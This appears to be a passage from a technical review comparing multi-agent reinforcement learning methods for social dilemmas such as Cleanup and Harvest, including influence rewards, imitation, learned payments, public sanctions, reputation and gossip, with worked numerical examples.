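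Finally, McKee's agents met new partners in every episode, while the five agents of 2018 always played together. Two agents can settle into cleaning more easily in a fixed group, but this can't be the main reason, since the altruists and the mixed populations also played with random partners and kept their orchards productive.

### Who eats and who works

A group's total return doesn't show how the agents divided the apples or the work. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, pairs of agents played Cleanup with a group reward, and all ten pairs ended up with one cleaner and one free-rider. Selfish pairs split in the same way, so the group reward didn't cause the split, but it lowered the equality score from 0.34 to 0.06, on a scale where 0 means that one agent gets everything. The split was also inefficient, since pairs with the paper's combined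 preference for altruism and equality did about the same amount of cleaning in total but got around 70 per cent more reward.

The pattern also appears in larger groups. Among Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents with access to true rewards, the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning in Cleanup. In Harvest, groups produced more apples when they had access to true rewards, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

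Several measures reveal such splits, but each can mislead when used alone:

- **Equality** falls when a few agents take most of the reward. But it can be high in a group that is uniformly poor, such as the 45° populations in HarvestPatch, which scored 0.97 while earning less than half as much as the altruists.
- **The lowest return** shows whether any agent ends up with nothing, but ignores how the rest are doing.
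- **Nash welfare** rises with the total and falls when returns are unequal. Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents averaged 306 points each in Cleanup but had a Nash welfare of only 70. Self-referenced inequity-averse agents averaged 271 and had a Nash welfare of 270. In Harvest, however, the control that ignored the other agents had the highest score.

None of these measures includes the work agents do, so researchers have to record separately how much each agent cleans. They also need to average each agent's returns over many episodes before applying the measures. Otherwise, a group whose members take turns cleaning looks the same as one in which the same agent always cleans.

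A high total doesn't always require an unequal division. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings for five agents in Cleanup. Up to a total of about 1,000 apples, settings that produced more also had higher Nash welfare, because in the poorer groups hardly anyone ate. Above that level, both measures kept rising in some settings, while in others the total rose but some agents received very little. McKee's mixed populations at 75° had both the highest return and the highest equality in Cleanup.

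The conflict is harder to avoid in Harvest, where extra harvesters get in each other's way. Even after learning to cooperate, Willis and colleagues' seven agents together collected less than a single agent did alone. The researchers point out that if rewards were shared equally, all seven would be better off with one harvesting and the other six staying in an empty corner. The six would benefit only if they actually received their share.

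The same condition applies to the cleaners in Cleanup. After training with reward exchange, one of Willis and colleagues' agents cleaned full-time and ate no apples. Suppose that each of the other six eats 100 apples, and every agent keeps 25 per cent of its reward and splits the rest equally among the others. Under a real contract, the cleaner receives 75 points and each of the others 87.5. If the exchange is used only to calculate training rewards, the cleaner behaves the same way but receives nothing, while the others keep 100 each.

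## Rewards for influence, reciprocity and reputation

Inequity aversion and group reward both depend on what every agent earns, which may be private outside a simulation. Researchers have also tried rewards based on what agents do, such as how much an agent affects the others' choices or how much of the work it takes on. Some of these rewards change an agent's own aims, while others change how the rest of the group treats it, which can give even a selfish agent a reason to cooperate.

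### Influence on other agents' actions

Jaques and colleagues gave agents an intrinsic reward for changing what other agents do. After each action, the algorithm works out what the others would probably have done if the agent had acted differently. Agent k's influence reward is

cₖ = Σⱼ D( p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ),

where the sum runs over the agents it can influence. The first term, p(aⱼ | aₖ), gives the probabilities of agent j's actions in response to what k actually did. The second, p(aⱼ), averages those probabilities over everything k might have done, weighted by how likely k was to do it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another.

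Suppose agent A either walks towards the orchard or stands still, each with probability 0.5. Agent B heads for the orchard with probability 0.9 if A walks and 0.1 if A stands still, so its average probability is 0.5. Whichever action A takes, it earns

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

If B ignored A, the reward would be zero. If A walked only one time in ten, B's average would drop to 0.18. Walking would then earn A about 1.24 and standing still about 0.03, for an average of 0.15. The reward therefore favours actions that are both varied and informative. In one recording of Cleanup, the influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so agents that couldn't see the orchard could tell from its movements whether there was anything to eat.

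The formula doesn't include apples or anyone's welfare, so A would earn the same 0.37 if its walking drove B away from the orchard. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the results may depend on the game. In a small test game, one agent could free another from a box, so influencing the other agent also meant helping it. The influence-seeking agent opened the box in 88 per cent of episodes, while a plain A3C agent never did.

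The researchers tried three versions of the influence reward. The basic one needs direct access to the other agents' policies, and its influencers can affect only ordinary agents, which act after them. In the second version, agents send one another symbols and earn the reward for messages that change what the listeners do. The listeners choose their movements only to earn game reward, so they have no reason to react to useless messages. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others' actions and uses these predictions to estimate its influence on the agents it can see. This version requires agents to observe one another's actions, but not their rewards or policies.

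| Agents | Cleanup, group return | Harvest, group return |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A3C | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted actions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than plain A3C, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. Jaques and colleagues write that agents with the influence reward surpassed the earlier scores of 275 and 750, which is true only if one picks a different version for each game. The scores also come from the best settings found in a search, with five runs each.

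### Letting a search find the reward

Designers can also use a search to choose the social reward, as Wang and colleagues did with their evolved reward networks. Those networks became selfish under individual selection with random partners, because selection on individual returns favours free-riders. Suppose each agent that cleans gives up 10 apples but makes 20 more grow, which all five agents share equally. If four agents clean, each of them gains 6 apples and the free-rider gains 16. Each agent would gain 10 if all five cleaned, and nothing if none did.

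Matching cooperative agents with each other changes this comparison, because cleaners who get 10 then compete against free-riders who get nothing. Wang and colleagues ranked agents in Cleanup by how often they had cleaned in the last episode. In Harvest, they counted an agent as cooperative if it had earned less than the group's average. Matching didn't help unless the agents also had reward networks. It also requires a reliable signal of who cooperates, which agents in these games don't normally have.

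Selecting a shared reward network by the group's total return also favours cleaning. In the example, a network that made everyone clean would score 50, and one that made everyone free-ride would score 0. The players' policies still competed on individual returns. The experiment shows that evolution can replace hand-tuning, but the researchers still had to choose the selection criterion.

The designer's standard is more explicit in a more recent search, *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026). The researchers recorded 500 games between agents that moved at random in a small version of Harvest, and removed some of the apples halfway through each game. They ranked the games by how well the group withstood the loss, based on apples eaten, apples left, inequality and the delays between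 meals. An algorithm used these rankings to infer a reward function that gives higher totals to higher-ranked games. PPO agents then learned from this reward combined with their own reward for eating.

In tests with two agents, three kinds of disruption and up to 5,000 steps, the agents ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of episodes. The researchers also applied the method to four agents on a larger map, with 50 test episodes per method:

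| Agents | Episodes in which they ate the last apple | Apples eaten | Episode length, out of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward plus own apples | 6 | 22.9 | 1,923 |
| PPO with own apples only | 25 | 16.7 | 1,450 |
| Random movement | 50 | 14.5 | 760 |

The agents with the inferred reward left more apples in the orchard and also ate more, so they were not just staying away from it. But the algorithm only had to find weights for six features that the researchers had designed by hand, including the number of apples left and the density of apples around each agent. This setup did best among the 27 configurations they compared. Neural networks that took the full map as input did worse, which Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues attribute to having too few ranked games. The method also assumes that agents see the whole map and that the researchers know when a disruption began.

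### Matching another agent's cooperation

Agents can't play tit-for-tat directly in a grid game, because there is no single cooperative move to copy. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead rewarded agents for matching how cooperative another agent had recently been. In each group of five, one "innovator" learned only from its own game reward. The other four were "imitators", with the extra reward

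−(Nᵢₘ − Nᵢₙᵥ)²,

where Nᵢₘ is the recent "niceness" of the imitator and Nᵢₙᵥ that of the innovator. Older actions count less in both totals.

The first of the researchers' two measures of niceness was a hand-written score. In Cleanup, an agent gains a point for each piece of waste it removes, and in Harvest it gains up to three points for each apple it eats, depending on how many other apples are nearby. If the innovator's score in Cleanup is 4 and an imitator's is 1, the imitator's penalty is 9 before scaling, and removing one more piece of waste reduces it to 4. An imitator that has cleaned more than the innovator can also reduce its penalty by stopping, so an innovator that stays in the orchard soon has fewer apples to eat.

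With the second measure, which is learned, the imitator estimates how much each of the innovator's actions raises or lowers the imitator's expected return, then applies the same estimates to its own behaviour. It needs the innovator's observations and actions, but not the innovator's rewards. The method works only if both agents have the same abilities and payoffs.

In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator cleaned much more and earned higher returns than groups of selfish agents. The innovator periodically set off to clean the river, and several imitators joined it. In Harvest, selfish agents depleted the apples early, collecting them on average a tenth of the way through the episode. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples at first, but then learned to harvest more sustainably. The hand-written score gave better and faster results in Harvest than the learned one.

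Two further tests in Cleanup help explain the success. Imitators that only copied the innovator's policy did no better than selfish agents, because such copying develops over many episodes and gives the innovator no feedback within one. The researchers also put several copies of a cooperative innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning. Cleaning and returns fell quickly. The innovator had learned that cooperation was rewarding when imitators were present, and it stopped cooperating when cooperation was no longer rewarding without them.

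### Paying one another

Agents could reward others for useful work instead of copying free-riders. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second neural network that sets rewards for the other agents, based on what the agent sees and what the others do. The recipient adds these rewards to the one it gets from the game. In a two-player version of Escape Room, for example, an agent loses 1 point by pulling the lever, so a reward of 2 points from the other agent leaves it 1 point ahead.

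Simply adding a "pay" action to an ordinary learner doesn't work reliably. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, often several episodes later, so the payer sees no benefit at the time. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the payment network in steps:

1. The agents play an episode, paying one another as they go.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its game reward and the payments it received.
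3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer calculates how its payments altered the others' updates, and how those updates changed its own game reward. It then adjusts the payments to increase that reward, minus a cost for paying.

The last step requires a model of how the other agents learn. The main version had direct access to their policies. In Escape Room, a version that estimated the policies from observed behaviour also worked, though more slowly.

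The researchers tested pairs of agents in Cleanup on maps of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 squares, with five runs each. One agent became a full-time cleaner, while the other ate almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. These pairs collected considerably more apples than inequity-averse agents or selfish actor-critic agents, even when the selfish agents had a "pay" action, and nearly as many as a pair trained centrally to maximise its joint reward. The selfish agents learned to clean but then lost time competing for the apples.

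The rewards the cleaner received from other agents existed only within the learning algorithm. Giving them did not reduce the giver's apple count, and the scores counted only apples. As with reward exchange, the cleaner would benefit in practice only if it could use what it received. An agent can also use rewards to exploit another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma between an agent that could give rewards and an ordinary learner, the first defected while its rewards kept the second cooperating. Together they earned about −3, compared with about −2 when both agents could give rewards. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent such exploitation.

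### Learning what the group punishes

In the 2018 experiments, an enforcer averse to being behind fined whoever was ahead. Vinitsky and colleagues instead had agents learn what to punish from one another, without reference to earnings. Whenever an agent has a chance to hit another with its beam, every agent learns whether it did so and what that agent saw beforehand. Each agent trains a classifier on these records to predict which situations lead to punishment. It receives a bonus for hitting someone when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty for hitting someone when its classifier does not. In the main experiments, the penalty was twice as large as the bonus.

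This can turn a small difference in how often agents are punished into a firm rule. In the two games studied, agents are grey if they have recently eaten and take on the colour of their work if they have recently planted or cleaned. Suppose early random behaviour leads agents to hit grey agents on 6 per cent of their chances and red agents on 2 per cent, with equal numbers of chances for each. The classifier gives punished and unpunished cases equal total weight in training, so it would learn to score grey agents at about 0.61 and red agents at about 0.33. Since the threshold for disapproval is 0.5, agents now get a bonus for hitting grey agents and a penalty for hitting red ones. Agents obey the rule because a first hit freezes them for 25 steps, and another soon afterwards takes away 10 points and removes them for 25 steps.

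The researchers used Allelopathic Harvest, where agents have to agree on a berry colour, and a version of Cleanup where they have to agree on which of two pollutants to remove. In both games, groups with the classifier coordinated better and collected more reward than A3C agents without it, even after subtracting the reward they lost by being hit. Agents with the classifier fired at one another as often as the A3C agents in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Cleanup. The improvement must therefore have come from whom they hit rather than from less firing.

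The rule that emerges may be a poor one. Some groups in Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which none of the agents preferred, because early chance behaviour had favoured them. The method also needed a fixed cut-off after which the classifiers stopped learning. Without it, returns in the Cleanup variant rose sharply and then fell, possibly because the agents stopped misbehaving and the classifiers, left without examples, could no longer identify what to punish. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than the A3C agents but worse than those with public records.

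### Reputation in human groups

Most of these methods borrow ideas from human behaviour, but none of the early papers checked them against people playing the same game. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition, every player had a distinct colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the other, the other players all looked the same and each person could see only their own record. People cleaned significantly more, and earned more, when others could identify them.

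The researchers also built agents that care how their cleaning compares with the group's. Each agent has the intrinsic reward

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is how much it has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The formula has the same shape as inequity aversion, but compares work instead of earnings, so here α penalises doing less than the others and β penalises doing more. The researchers drew α from between 2.4 and 3.0 and β from between 0.16 and 0.20. With values of 2.7 and 0.18, an agent that is 3 units below the average loses 8.1, while one that is 3 units above it loses only 0.54.

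If nobody cleans, nobody is penalized, as with inequity aversion. But once one agent happens to clean, the others fall below the average and have a strong reason to join in. The formula also doesn't protect a cleaner that ends up with fewer apples, because it doesn't compare apple counts.

Like the people, the agents cleaned more and earned more when they were identifiable. This similarity is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the anonymous condition corrupted the information about cleaning that the agents relied on. How they shared the work is more informative, because the reward doesn't specify it. Both people and agents took turns at the river instead of dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more consistently earned more. The researchers suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover because, when a cleaner returns to the orchard, the others can expect apples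 to become scarce unless one of them takes over.

The study also raises a problem for the earlier rewards as models of people. Inequity aversion, social value orientation, imitation and social influence don't depend on agents knowing who is who, so the researchers argue that anonymity should make no difference to them. These rewards can still be used to improve results in a simulation. The reputation model is limited too, because every agent must know from the start that cleaning is the behaviour that counts towards reputation.

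### Gossip

The latest work on reputation, *Gossip Agents* (October 2026), studies Harvest instead of Cleanup. Wu and Silva trained ten DQN agents that form opinions of one another, between −1 and 1, from what they see. An agent's opinion of another falls if the other eats one of the last two apples in view or fires at an agent in good standing. It rises if the other stands next to one of the last two apples and leaves it. An agent that can see no apples lowers its opinion of everyone in view. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation does not affect opinions.

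Depending on the experiment, agents then average their opinions with those of nearby agents or the whole population, or leave them unchanged. An agent's reputation is the other agents' average opinion of it, smoothed over recent updates. The algorithm adds this number to the agent's game reward at every step. Over ten runs, agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each on average, regardless of how widely they shared opinions. Agents without reputations peaked at about 67 early in training, then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the patches.

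In 2017, agents in Harvest recovered by using time-outs to keep one another off the map. Here, agents with reputations spent less time in time-out than agents without them, but still collected more apples later in the episode. That gain can't be due to fewer active harvesters, so the agents must have learned some restraint.

It is less clear how much of this restraint came from gossip. Even agents that never shared an opinion did well, because the algorithm still used everyone's private opinions to calculate their rewards. Those rewards were also large. Over 1,000 steps, 110 apples are worth 0.11 per step, so an agent with a steady reputation of 0.2 earns more from its reputation than from eating. Opinions improve when an agent spares one of the last apples, so the algorithm in effect rewarded restraint directly.

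Spreading gossip more widely made harvesting more sustainable and helped agents direct their time-outs at those with bad reputations. But when opinions spread to the whole population, returns became less equal, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation was a target everywhere and struggled to recover. Gossip among neighbours kept most of the benefit without making returns less equal. All the agents reported their opinions truthfully, so the experiments don't show what would happen if an agent could gain by lying about a rival.

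### Changing aims or changing treatment

One way to compare these methods is to ask what a purely selfish agent would face if it joined the group.

| Method | What the other agents need to know | What a selfish agent would face |
|---|---|---|
| Social influence | Others' actions or, in the basic version, policies | No designed response |
| Evolved rewards | Others' rewards | Whatever response evolved, possibly fines |
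| Reward inferred from ranked games | The whole map | No designed response |
| Imitation | Its observations and actions | Less cooperation when it stops cooperating |
| Learned incentives | Others' observations and actions, and how they learn | Payment for useful work |
| Public sanctions | Every punishment and what led to it | Hits for behaviour the group punishes |
| Reputation model of 2025 | How much each agent has cleaned | No designed response |
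| Gossip | Nearby behaviour and others' opinions | Time-outs directed at agents with bad reputations |

Social influence, the inferred reward and the 2025 reputation model work by changing agents' own reward functions. Evolved rewards do too, although they may also lead agents to fine one another. The 2025 model belongs with these methods despite its name, because its extra reward gives an agent an incentive to keep up with the group's cleaning but gives no one a reason to treat free-riders worse. Such methods suit a designer who controls every agent, but a selfish newcomer could exploit the others' restraint, as it could with agents averse to being ahead.

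Imitation, payments and public sanctions change how other agents respond to an agent's behavior. Eccles and colleagues' experiment shows this most clearly, because the innovator had no social reward and cooperated only while the imitators were there. *Gossip Agents* combines a reward for good reputation with time-outs, and its results don't separate the effects of the two.

Changing how others respond still leaves some need for social motives. Agents have to imitate, punish or reward others, and all but one of these methods give them an extra reward for doing so. In the exception, by Yang and colleagues, agents reward others only when it increases their own game reward. That works well with one harvester and one cleaner. With four harvesters, each would benefit from a clean river no matter who rewarded the cleaner, so rewarding the cleaner would itself become a public good. Yang and colleagues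 tested the method with five agents, but only in Escape Room, so it remains open whether a larger group in Cleanup would reward its cleaners.
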